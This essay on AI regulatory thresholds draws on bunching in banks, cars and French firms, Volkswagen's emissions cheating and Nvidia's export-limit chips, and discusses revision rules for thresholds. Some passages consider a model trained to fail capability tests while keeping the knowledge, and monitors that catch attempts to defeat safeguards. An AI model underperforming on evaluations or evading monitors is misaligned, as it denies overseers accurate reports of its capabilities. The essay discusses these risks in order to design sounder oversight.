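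Wijk and colleagues admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their decisions about how to write and edit their report, though they stand by its conclusions. A legal duty to report would reduce this problem, because a company couldn't avoid criticism by keeping quiet.

A company can also promise to stop when something surprises it, without specifying in advance what that might be. OpenAI now has a limited rule of this kind. If its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, without having to estimate the harm first. But the monitors only look for certain kinds of behaviour, such as data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards, and wouldn't detect that a model had started to flatter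 people.

A broader rule could require staff to predict a range for each of 20 results before testing a model, from exam scores to how often the model agrees with a user who is wrong. If too many results fell outside their ranges, the company would delay the release until it could explain why. If each range had a 95 per cent chance of being right and the results were independent, at least one would miss by luck 64 per cent of the time, so a single miss would be a poor reason for delay. Three or more would miss by luck only about 8 per cent of the time. The company would have to publish the ranges, or at least give them to an outsider, before the tests. Otherwise staff could make them so wide that no result would fall outside them.

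## Do regulated firms design products to sit just under a fixed threshold?

A developer that knows where a threshold lies can build a model to stay below it. Companies in other industries have faced fixed thresholds for decades, and economists have found many of them clustering just on the cheaper side, a pattern known as bunching.

### How to detect a pile-up

A hypothetical rule applies to firms with 100 or more employees. To estimate how many firms of each size there would be without the rule, a researcher counts the firms of each size and fits a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out sizes near 100.

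| Employees | Firms expected without the rule | Firms observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–94 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| 95–99 | 40 | 70 | +30 |
| 100–104 | 38 | 17 | −21 |
| 105–109 | 36 | 27 | −9 |
| 110–114 | 34 | 34 | 0 |

There are 30 extra firms just below the threshold and 30 missing above it. If the missing firms shrank from the middle of their size bands to 97 employees, they lost an average of 6.5 employees each.

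Researchers can also use the pile-up to estimate what the rule costs firms, without asking the firms themselves, which have a reason to exaggerate. A firm that would have had 107 employees and settles for 97 probably loses some profit, so it must expect the rule to cost at least that much.

A pile-up near 100 might reflect people's preference for round numbers rather than a response to the rule. Researchers can check whether it existed before the rule, whether it also occurs at other round numbers, and whether it moves when the threshold changes.

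### Smaller banks and heavier cars

The Dodd–Frank Act, an American banking law of 2010, set stricter rules for banks with more than $10 billion in assets and stricter ones still above $50 billion. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, found that banks clustered just below both thresholds. Banks had not clustered there before the law, and they did not cluster below $20 billion or $40 billion. The clustering implied that the rules cost banks the equivalent of a 0.41 per cent tax on profits at the lower threshold and another 0.11 per cent at the upper one. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, that is about $4.2 million a year, much less than estimates based on banks' own reports usually imply. The clustering shrank after Congress relaxed the rules in 2018.

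Some business moved to smaller banks. The International Center for Law & Economics (2026), a think tank critical of fixed thresholds, notes that financial technology companies work with partner banks that have less than $10 billion in assets, which are exempt from limits on card fees. Five partner banks with $9 billion each can hold a total of $45 billion without any reaching the threshold.

Japanese carmakers made cars heavier to qualify for easier fuel-economy targets, which fell in steps as weight increased. At 1,520 kilograms, for example, the target dropped from 13 to 10.5 kilometres per litre, so a carmaker could ease its obligations by adding a little weight to a car just under that mark. Car weights therefore clustered at or just above the cutoffs.

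Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, counted the car versions on sale in each 10-kilogram weight band. Between 2001 and 2008, there were 3.75 times as many at 1,520 kilograms as their smooth curve predicted. They estimate that the rules led carmakers to make about 10 per cent of all versions heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms. When the government moved the weight thresholds in 2009, the clusters moved too, which a preference for certain weights can't easily explain.

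The extra weight made the cars burn more fuel, which the rules were meant to save, and made them more dangerous to pedestrians and people in other vehicles. Ito and Sallee roughly estimate that the added weight in each year's new cars would cause about 100 additional deaths over the cars' lifetimes.

### Changing the firm or changing the paperwork

In the early 2000s, French firms with 50 employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and take on several other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax records to show that the number of firms rises just below 50 employees and then drops sharply. The shortage lasted until about 59 employees. About 12 per cent of firms with 49 employees stayed at that size for two years running, compared with 4 per cent at 47. Garicano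 and colleagues concluded that the rules cost firms the same as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour.

But employers had reported those headcounts themselves. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, recalculated them from social security records of individual workers, and the peak at 49 disappeared. Firms with 50 workers were unusually likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, to bring the declared total to 49. Some firms seem to have left out more than 20 workers to reach that number. They risked little, because the tax authorities generally didn't use the figure to calculate tax.

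Declaring a false headcount seems to have let firms avoid setting up a works council. Among firms with a single site, the share with a council rose from about 25 to 60 per cent when the declared headcount reached 50. It didn't jump when the reconstructed workforce reached 50, although the legal duty depended on the actual workforce.

Garicano and colleagues had considered cheating and doubted that it explained much. They pointed to France's many inspectors and to other changes near the line, such as employees working about 3.6 per cent longer. Under-reporting could also produce some of these signs. If 51 people do the work and a researcher divides their hours by a declared headcount of 49, each person seems to work 4 per cent longer. The two teams still disagree about the size of the break in the social security data, but the break is much weaker there than in the tax records. Many firms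 that appeared to stay small had probably grown anyway.

Volkswagen's emissions software is a better-known case of cheating. In 2015, American regulators revealed that the company had programmed its diesel cars to recognise an official test and clean their exhaust properly only during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A Japanese carmaker that added 20 kilograms did sell a heavier car, whereas Volkswagen's cars met the limit only in the laboratory. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road.

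Independent measurement can distinguish redesign from cheating. Redesigned products still cluster just under the threshold when someone else measures them. If the cluster appears only in the companies' own figures, or only under test conditions, someone is probably cheating.

### Nvidia's chips for China

In the closest case in AI, no statistics are needed to detect this behavior, because Nvidia said openly that it was designing chips to stay under the limits. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that reached both of two limits. The first was a performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs per second by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a rate of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips.

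Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gave it a score of 4,992 (312 × 16), and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Within weeks, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but slower links. Nvidia said the chip met the government's test and nobody could program it to exceed the limit. The H800, a version of the stronger H100, followed in 2023.

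| Chip for China | Performance score | Links to other chips (gigabytes a second) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800, based on the A100 | 4,992, unchanged | 400, down from 600 | About 2, unchanged |
| H800, based on the H100 | About 15,800, unchanged | 400, down from 900 | 3.35, unchanged |
| H20, compared with the H100 | 2,368, down from about 15,800 | 900, unchanged | 4.0, up from 3.35 |

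The slower links made it harder, but not impossible, to train one large model on many chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers arranged the work so that the chips kept calculating while data travelled between them. This took skill and effort, so the limit had some effect, though much less than the government wanted.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the condition about links. It restricted any chip with a score of 4,800 or more, and many weaker ones based on their performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a density between 1.6 and 3.2 had to score below 2,400 to avoid restriction. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of 2.9, and it scored 148 × 16 = 2,368.

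This time Nvidia had to give up about 85 per cent of the H100's performance score, so the revised rule was much more effective at limiting training. But the rule didn't limit memory speed, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's. When a model generates text, a chip often spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating. This omission mattered more as developers built models that reason at length before answering.

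Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line to enable AI work, she would control it the next day. The government did not require licences for the H20, or for chips that matched its memory or link speeds, until April 2025, under a new administration. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion that quarter. By August the government had agreed to license the H20 in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and in December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, whose score is more than six times the H20's. That political decision made the limits much less important, after officials had spent three years closing gaps in them.

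### Have developers built models to fit under thresholds?

There doesn't seem to be a well-documented case of a developer shrinking a model to avoid a compute threshold. Studies have examined how employers, cars and banks cluster around regulatory thresholds, but there is no established equivalent for AI models, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that no developer has done this.

Such a study would be difficult. Suppose 30 models have training computation within a factor of ten of the EU's threshold, and a researcher sorts them into ten bands expected to hold about three each. The band just below the line would hold six or more by chance about one time in twelve, so finding six there would be only weak evidence that firms were aiming for it. Outsiders also have to estimate the computation for many models. If their estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, a model trained with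 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP might appear anywhere from 0.45 to 1.8 × 10^25, on either side of the line.

A model that falls below a regulatory threshold was not necessarily designed to avoid it. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A standard rule of thumb multiplies these numbers together and then by six, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25. DeepSeek had a limited supply of chips and a strong reason to save money, which explains the size of the training run without European law. A model at 0.98 × 10^25 FLOP from a company with computing power to spare would be more suspicious. An internal memo explaining the choice, or a training run that stopped early for no technical reason, would be better evidence than the number alone.

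At least one developer clearly didn't stay under the EU's threshold. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, nearly four times the threshold, and released it in July 2024, after the EU had adopted the AI Act. The Act's duties for such models didn't apply until a year later, so this shows only that Meta didn't train a smaller model in response to the coming rules.

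The most suggestive case for capability thresholds is Anthropic's expert trial of Claude Opus 4.5, which found an uplift of 1.97 against a threshold of 2. If results were equally likely to fall anywhere between 1.5 and 2.5, about 3 per cent would land that close below the threshold. But this is one trial, picked out afterwards because it looked odd, and Anthropic published the figure itself. The result is a good reason to ask how Anthropic scored the plans, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic weakened the model or adjusted the result.

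Developers sometimes deliberately make models less capable of dangerous work. Before training gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, OpenAI filtered some hazardous biology and chemistry material out of the training data. It also trained a copy to be as dangerous as OpenAI could make it, and concluded that even this version didn't reach its High threshold. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, since nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released. Still, if the filtering worked, it made the model less dangerous as well as less able to reach the threshold.

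### When staying below the line is a success

Most people who drive at 49 in a 50 zone are obeying the law, not evading it. If a developer removes a model's ability to help with biological weapons and the model then falls below a biological threshold, the threshold has served its purpose, whatever the developer's motive.

Harm arises when a company can lower the measured quantity without lowering the danger by as much. Japanese carmakers could even increase the harm, because a heavier car earned an easier target and burned more fuel. Asset size is a similarly weak measure of a bank's risk. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Trouble with Bright Lines in Financial Regulation* calls it a rough proxy for complexity and risk, and cites the failures of three American banks in 2023.

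By this standard, compute thresholds are more open to harmful avoidance than capability thresholds. A developer could train with less computation and compensate by using better algorithms, having the model reason for longer, or training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Each method can produce a model nearly as dangerous as the one the developer would otherwise have built. But avoiding a capability threshold is harmless only if the developer actually lowers the capability. A model trained to fail one set of questions may still have the knowledge to answer them, and a user might recover it with a little more training. OpenAI checked for this when it tried to make gpt-oss dangerous.

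Even if developers honestly keep their models just under a limit, the total risk can be higher than the regulator planned for if it expected most models to be well under. For example, if the regulator divided the tolerated risk among five models and each developer uses its full share, a sixth model would push the total above the tolerated level.

### Rules that are harder to avoid

A regulator can weaken the incentive to stop just below a threshold by increasing duties gradually with the amount of compute used. Suppose the duties cost $10 million and all begin at 10^25 FLOP. A developer planning a training run 1 per cent above that threshold can save $10 million by cutting the run slightly. If the duties instead grow evenly from nothing at half the threshold to the full amount at one and a half times the threshold, the same cut saves only about $100,000.

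Gradual duties don't remove the incentive, however. Ito and Sallee show that a smooth schedule still encourages every company to shift the measured quantity a little. Replacing one large step with many small ones may not help much either, since Japan's 2009 rules had more and narrower steps and carmakers clustered at nearly all of them. Some protections also can't be scaled gradually. A developer can run more tests on a riskier model, but partly protecting the model's weights from theft is little better than leaving them unprotected.

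Using several measures works only if the rule combines them correctly. The 2022 chip rule applied only to chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could avoid it by lowering either one, and it chose the one that mattered less to its customers. If reaching either limit had been enough, the A800 would have needed a lower performance score too. But a rule that applies when any one measure is high will also catch more harmless products, and it will still miss anything it doesn't measure, such as the H20's memory. Complicated definitions are also harder to check. Askenazy and colleagues found that the French legal headcount was so hard to calculate that workers and unions couldn't verify it, which made under-reporting easier.

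Undisclosed tests are a good defence against cheating. A developer can't train a model to fail questions the developer has never seen, just as Volkswagen couldn't program its cars for a route that researchers chose. A regulator could still fix the threshold in advance by publishing the danger being tested for, the required score and the scoring rules, while an independent body keeps the questions secret. That body could publish a digital fingerprint of the questions before the test and the questions themselves after retiring them, so that outsiders could confirm that nobody had changed the test to suit the result. Retired questions about biological weapons might still be too dangerous to publish.

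An anti-avoidance clause either blocks ways around a threshold that its drafters foresaw or lets officials act against ones they didn't. California's SB 53 does the former. It counts later fine-tuning towards a model's training computation, and includes affiliates' revenue in the test for whether a developer is large. A company therefore can't avoid the thresholds by splitting training into stages or its business into subsidiaries. Clauses of this kind are easy to apply because nobody has to prove that the company intended to avoid the threshold.

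Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below 10^25 FLOP, based on factors such as its capabilities and number of users. A developer therefore gains much less by stopping training at 0.98 × 10^25 FLOP. But developers can no longer be sure whether a model below the threshold will be designated, and officials have to be willing to use the power. Raimondo's promise to act the next day also depended on officials' willingness, and the H20 stayed on sale for more than a year after she made it.

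Whichever design a regulator chooses, it will need information about models below the threshold. It could require developers to report training runs from a tenth of the compute threshold upwards, with no other duties attached. There would be too few models to test reliably whether they cluster just under the threshold, but officials could ask any developer whose model came within, say, 20 per cent of it to explain how it chose the model's size.

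## Can a commitment fix the rule for revising a threshold instead of its value?

The American government rewrote its limits on chip exports a year after setting them, and Japan changed its weight classes for cars in 2009. In both cases, officials decided at the time whether to change the thresholds and on what grounds. A revision rule instead sets out in advance when a threshold may change, who may change it and what evidence is required.

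Fixing the rule for revising a threshold is the main attempt to keep the benefit of an early commitment without claiming to know where danger begins. A developer that can't defend a threshold of 50 on some test can still promise not to move it just because its new model has scored 55. That promise depends much less on the science because it concerns the developer's own conduct.

### Five designs

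The simplest design is a review on a set date. A named person or body must reconsider the threshold by then, whether or not anything has gone wrong, and publish the decision with reasons. The decision can be to leave the threshold unchanged.

An indexed threshold moves by formula. If a compute threshold starts at 10^25 FLOP and training efficiency triples every year, the threshold after *t* years is 10^25 ÷ 3^*t*. This would keep the threshold from becoming outdated without a new political decision, but it would also cover smaller and smaller developers. Anterola and colleagues propose an indexed threshold for automated AI research, which a model crosses if it makes AI progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months. At five times the trend, developers would make 15 months' progress in those three months, 12 more than usual. Anthropic's measure, two years of progress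 in one, also amounts to 12 extra months but takes a year to observe. Whoever writes such a rule has to fix the period used to calculate the trend, because otherwise faster progress would gradually raise the trend and the threshold with it.

A company can also name findings that require a review before the next scheduled one, such as a serious attack carried out with a model that was under the threshold.

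Under a ratchet, a company may tighten its threshold on its own but needs an outside body's consent to loosen it. Some changes, such as Anthropic's replacement of its autonomy tasks in 2024, are neither clearly stricter nor clearly looser. A ratchet therefore needs a rule that doubtful changes count as loosening.

The last design is for a threshold that nobody can write yet. The company names the danger, sets a deadline for a proper threshold, and states a strict rule that will apply if the deadline passes without one. Adaptive licensing in medicine is similar. *Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) presented it as a form of planned adaptation. Regulators approve a drug early but conditionally, and only for patients whose likely benefit justifies the risk. They then adjust the licence as evidence arrives from patient registries and health records.

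### A specimen clause

The following invented clause combines most of these designs. Its numbers are also invented, and it uses the simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

1. A model is over the threshold if it completes all 32 steps at least once in 60 attempts, with 100 million tokens for each attempt.
2. The developer may offer a model that is over the threshold only to vetted users.
3. Five specialists, whom the developer neither chooses nor pays, review the threshold every March and publish their reasons.
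4. The panel must also begin a review within 14 days of either of two findings. One is that a model under the threshold gave essential help in an attack costing more than $100 million. The other is that a downloadable model over the threshold has been available for a year, and surveys of companies rule out a rise of more than 25 per cent in successful attacks.
5. The developer may make the threshold stricter at any time. Making it looser takes four of the panel's five votes, and a looser threshold never applies to a model that has already finished training.
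6. Any other decision takes three votes. If the panel hasn't decided within 90 days of starting a review, the threshold falls to 20 steps until it does.

Suppose a downloadable model completes the attack in January. A year later, surveys estimate the change in successful attacks at between a fall of 8 per cent and a rise of 19 per cent, so the panel must begin a review. Four members conclude that the simulation is too easy because nobody defends the network, and vote for a harder version with active defenders. The developer has a finished model that can complete the old attack but not the new one. That model stays restricted because the change applies only to later models. The developer may lose a lot of revenue on a harmless model, but it gains nothing by arguing for a test that it already knows the model would pass.

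Suppose instead that a model never gets past step 26, so its developer releases it to the public. Five months later, criminals run several hundred copies together and do $400 million of damage to a chain of hospitals. Two panel members want to lower the threshold to 20 steps and two want 25. The fifth blames the hospitals' security and would keep the threshold at 32. No proposal has three votes, but if the panel is still divided on day 90, the threshold will fall to 20. The fifth member therefore joins the two who want 25, and the developer has to withdraw the model from public use.

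The panel never found out exactly where the danger begins. It had good evidence that 32 was too high, and a deadline that made agreement more attractive than delay. But the two strictest members had no reason to compromise, because they could get what they wanted by waiting. The level of the default therefore matters almost as much as the threshold itself, and 20 was only a guess. The clause also did nothing to prevent the first attack.

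### Five American examples out of 32

Governments have tried revision rules for decades, mostly without success. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, examined 32 American programmes for revising existing rules. They counted a programme as "planned adaptation" only if it had both a prior commitment to reconsider a policy from scratch and a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that review. Only five qualified: air quality, aircraft safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for people and for animals.

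Six of the others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and McCray and colleagues couldn't confirm that anyone had kept those promises. Some agencies changed rules without gathering evidence, while others gathered evidence but left their rules alone. The road safety agency, for example, published studies of how its past rules had worked, but its staff didn't know of any rule that had changed as a result.

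In all five successful programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide whether to change the rule. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, shows why. It belonged to the transport department until 1975. After cargo doors failed on some DC-10 aircraft, critics accused the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House of resisting the Board's recommendations, and Congress made the Board independent. The Board can't change safety rules itself, but it has made over 10,000 recommendations, and the relevant authorities have adopted more than 80 per cent of them.

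Outsiders also had to impose this kind of arrangement. McCray and colleagues found no agency that had promoted it enthusiastically. Officials worried about looking inconsistent and about the cost of reopening old decisions, and some asked whether it was fair to enforce a rule that might soon change. AI companies have similar reasons to dislike revision rules, and they also have an interest in releasing models.

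### Air-quality reviews that run late

Air quality is the most developed of the five cases. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on six common pollutants every five years. EPA scientists summarise the research, an outside committee checks the summary, and policy officials then consider whether to recommend a new limit.

The reviews have often run late, and some began only after a court ordered them. EPA's *Timeline of Particulate Matter (PM) National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)* lists decisions on airborne particles in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2013, 2020 and 2024. The average gap between 1987 and 2020 was more than eight years. Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026), a law firm's survey, reported in April that the reviews of the other five pollutants were all overdue, counting five years from each pollutant's last review.

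| Pollutant | Last review | Next review due | Approximate delay by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 2011 | 2016 | 10 years |
| Lead | 2016 | 2021 | 5 years |
| Nitrogen oxides | 2018 | 2023 | 3 years |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2019 | 2024 | 2 years |
| Ozone | 2020 | 2025 | Less than a year |
| Particles | 2024 | 2029 | None |

EPA has also missed other deadlines under the same law. In 2005 GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found 19 required risk assessments past their eight-year deadline. *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, reviewed more than 1,000 deadlines and concluded that EPA had missed 84 per cent of them, by an average of 4.3 years. The think tank is a critic of the agency, but the dates in the table also show missed deadlines.

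When EPA misses a review, the old limit stays in force. Citizens can sue, and environmental groups used to do so regularly. According to Jenner & Block, they have stopped because they expect a review under the present administration to produce a result they dislike. A deadline that someone must enforce is weak when the likely enforcers prefer the old threshold. A strict default avoids this problem because it takes effect without a lawsuit.

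Even so, the late reviews have changed a great deal. EPA lowered the annual limit for fine particles from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to 12 and then to 9. It also changed what it measured, from all suspended particles to those under 10 micrometres and later to those under 2.5, as studies linked the smaller particles more closely to illness. A formula for adjusting the original number could not have changed which particles were measured. AI regulators may need the same freedom to change what they measure, for instance by replacing a compute threshold with a capability threshold.

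The reviews also created demand for research. Congress paid for a ten-year programme on particles to inform the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues argue that people have little reason to fund studies of a question that officials regard as closed. If that also holds for AI, a scheduled review might be the best way to get funding for the next large laboratory trial.

### Who controls the review?

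A government can weaken a review without missing the deadline. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards* (2020), the law lets the head of EPA choose the review procedures, and in 2018 the agency announced plans to speed up reviews while disbanding a specialist panel that had advised on one pollutant. A revision rule for AI would therefore need to protect the review panel's membership and budget as well as the timetable.

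Courts can make a limit harder to loosen, somewhat like a ratchet. After the change of administration in 2025, EPA stopped defending the limit of 9 micrograms and asked a federal appeals court to strike it down, which would have restored the limit of 12. The court refused in June 2026 (King 2026, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*). EPA can still try to loosen the limit, but it would have to make a new rule and defend its reasons.

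But the limit has little effect until EPA lists the areas that exceed it. The law gave EPA two years to do this, and health and environmental groups sued in April 2026 because it hadn't. An agency that can't revoke a threshold may still be able to delay its effects, so an AI clause should also say when protections begin.

### Legal powers to update AI thresholds

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission raise or lower the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and add benchmarks and other indicators, when this is necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The Commission makes these changes through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a set period. This is much faster than amending the Act itself. But the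 Act sets no timetable for using this power, and if the Commission does nothing, the threshold stays where it is.

California's SB 53 sets a date for review but gives the reviewer less power. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. It must consider whether developers could tell before training that the law would apply to them, and whether outsiders could verify whether it does. Only the legislature can change the definitions. The annual review doesn't cover the definition of a catastrophe, so the figures of 50 people and one billion dollars have no scheduled review.

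Both laws mainly provide for updating the rule about who is covered. Neither becomes stricter by default if officials miss a review, or specifies a finding about actual harm that would require them to act. The capability thresholds that trigger protections remain in the companies' frameworks, and the companies can revise them.

### Anthropic's missing cyber threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective that May, deferred its cyber threshold to "a future iteration of this policy". The company promised to consult experts and test its models in the meantime, and hoped to publish updates about every six months. It set no deadline for the threshold and did not specify what evidence would determine it.

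Although a missing threshold led to no added protection, Anthropic did use a strict default elsewhere in the same policy, where an unclear test result led to more protection.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026, dropped cyber before the company had set a threshold for it. Williams and Freund note that cyber had been under assessment but was never a formal category. They found no explanation for the change in the new policy, and suggest that Anthropic may have come to think cyberattacks unlikely to be catastrophic. Claude Mythos Preview followed two months later, and Anterola and colleagues judge that it met OpenAI's definition of High cyber capability.

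A deadline could have changed this. Suppose Anthropic had promised in May 2025 that, if it hadn't written its own cyber threshold within six months, it would adopt the strictest one any leading rival had published. OpenAI had published its High and Critical levels a month earlier, so this default needed no new science. If Anthropic had then missed the November deadline, Mythos Preview would probably have been subject to a written threshold on release.

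The protections in April 2026 might have been much the same, since Anthropic restricted the model anyway. But in February, removing the category would have meant cancelling a rule already in force. Anthropic could still have done that, as it did with its promise to pause. A company can cancel a default in its own policy whenever it wants, unless an outsider has to agree.

The undefined higher safety levels are a harder case. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it would describe the ASL-4 protections before training or deploying a model that reached the relevant threshold. But nobody knows exactly what a model can do until after training, so the company could have missed this deadline without noticing. Version 3.0 removed the higher levels, which Williams and Freund say were never clearly defined. Anthropic now considers it "overly rigid" to specify protections so far ahead.

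A very strict default would probably have failed here. If Anthropic had promised to adopt RAND's highest security level until it wrote its own, it would have faced the long pause that it later refused to accept. Requiring an outside review of every new model until the definitions existed would have been easier to tolerate. A default has to be burdensome enough that the company does the missing work, but not so burdensome that it drops the policy.

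### Does the problem just move up a level?

Critics can object that researchers who don't understand how AI causes harm well enough to fix a threshold may not know which findings should change it either. To write the specimen clause, someone had to decide that a 25 per cent rise in attacks matters, that surveys can detect one, and that a hundred million dollars of damage is enough to force a review.

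Defenders of such a commitment can reply that people can agree on what would count as evidence before they agree on where the threshold belongs. One person may think a model becomes dangerous when it reaches step 20 of the simulated attack and another may think step 32, but both can accept, without a complete theory of how AI causes harm, that the threshold is too high if a model below it helps to cripple a hospital chain.

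Air quality regulation offers some support, because experts agreed that a limit was wrong without agreeing on the right one. Before the 2024 decision, EPA's scientific committee unanimously judged the limit of 12 micrograms per cubic metre inadequate, according to *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026). Most members favoured a new limit between 8 and 10, and a minority favoured one between 10 and 11. However, the committee could draw on decades of health research, and AI regulators have no equivalent.

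The reply works best for cyberattacks, because they are common enough for a change to show up eventually. It is weaker for biological weapons, where the decisive finding might be an attack that kills thousands of people, so the commitment has to name a less conclusive finding, such as the result of a laboratory trial. The future biological threshold that Anterola and colleagues describe is a condition of this kind. Nobody has the estimates it requires, but researchers can at least use it to decide what to measure next. For loss of control, people disagree even about what a reassuring result would look like, so a revision rule may have to rely on dates and defaults.

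Agreement beforehand can also break down when the evidence is ambiguous, like the results of the laboratory trial that Anthropic supported. A good revision rule therefore needs to cover what happens after an unclear result. Scientists can't make that choice for everyone else, because it is about who should bear the consequences of uncertainty.

### Good reasons and bad ones

When version 3.0 appeared, Karnofsky wrote that it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but not hard to change every policy for any reason. He thought critics had treated the old policy as sacred and any loosening as dishonourable, whatever the argument for it. Revision rules are meant to hinder changes made for bad reasons without hindering the rest, but no rule can detect motives. A rule can only limit the situations in which bad reasons are likely to prevail, for example by excluding finished models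 from a looser threshold or by letting outsiders vote.

Publishing the reasons for each revision also helps. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. They also found that outsiders can't easily tell this from sensible adaptation unless the company publishes a log of changes with its reasons. They add that a stated risk tolerance makes weakening easier to see, because readers can compare each new threshold with it.

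Anthropic has adopted some milder versions of these ideas. Under version 3.0 of its policy, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a Risk Report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on how little risk Anthropic adds to what rivals already create. The company also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's protections if they are more effective and cost about the same, which can only make its own stricter. A third party checks every year whether it has followed its main procedures. But none of these bodies has to consent before Anthropic loosens the policy.

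An outside panel might have approved much of version 3.0, since even Williams and Freund came to see it more positively. The panel would have been less likely to approve removing the cyber category, because Anthropic gave no reason that anyone could assess.
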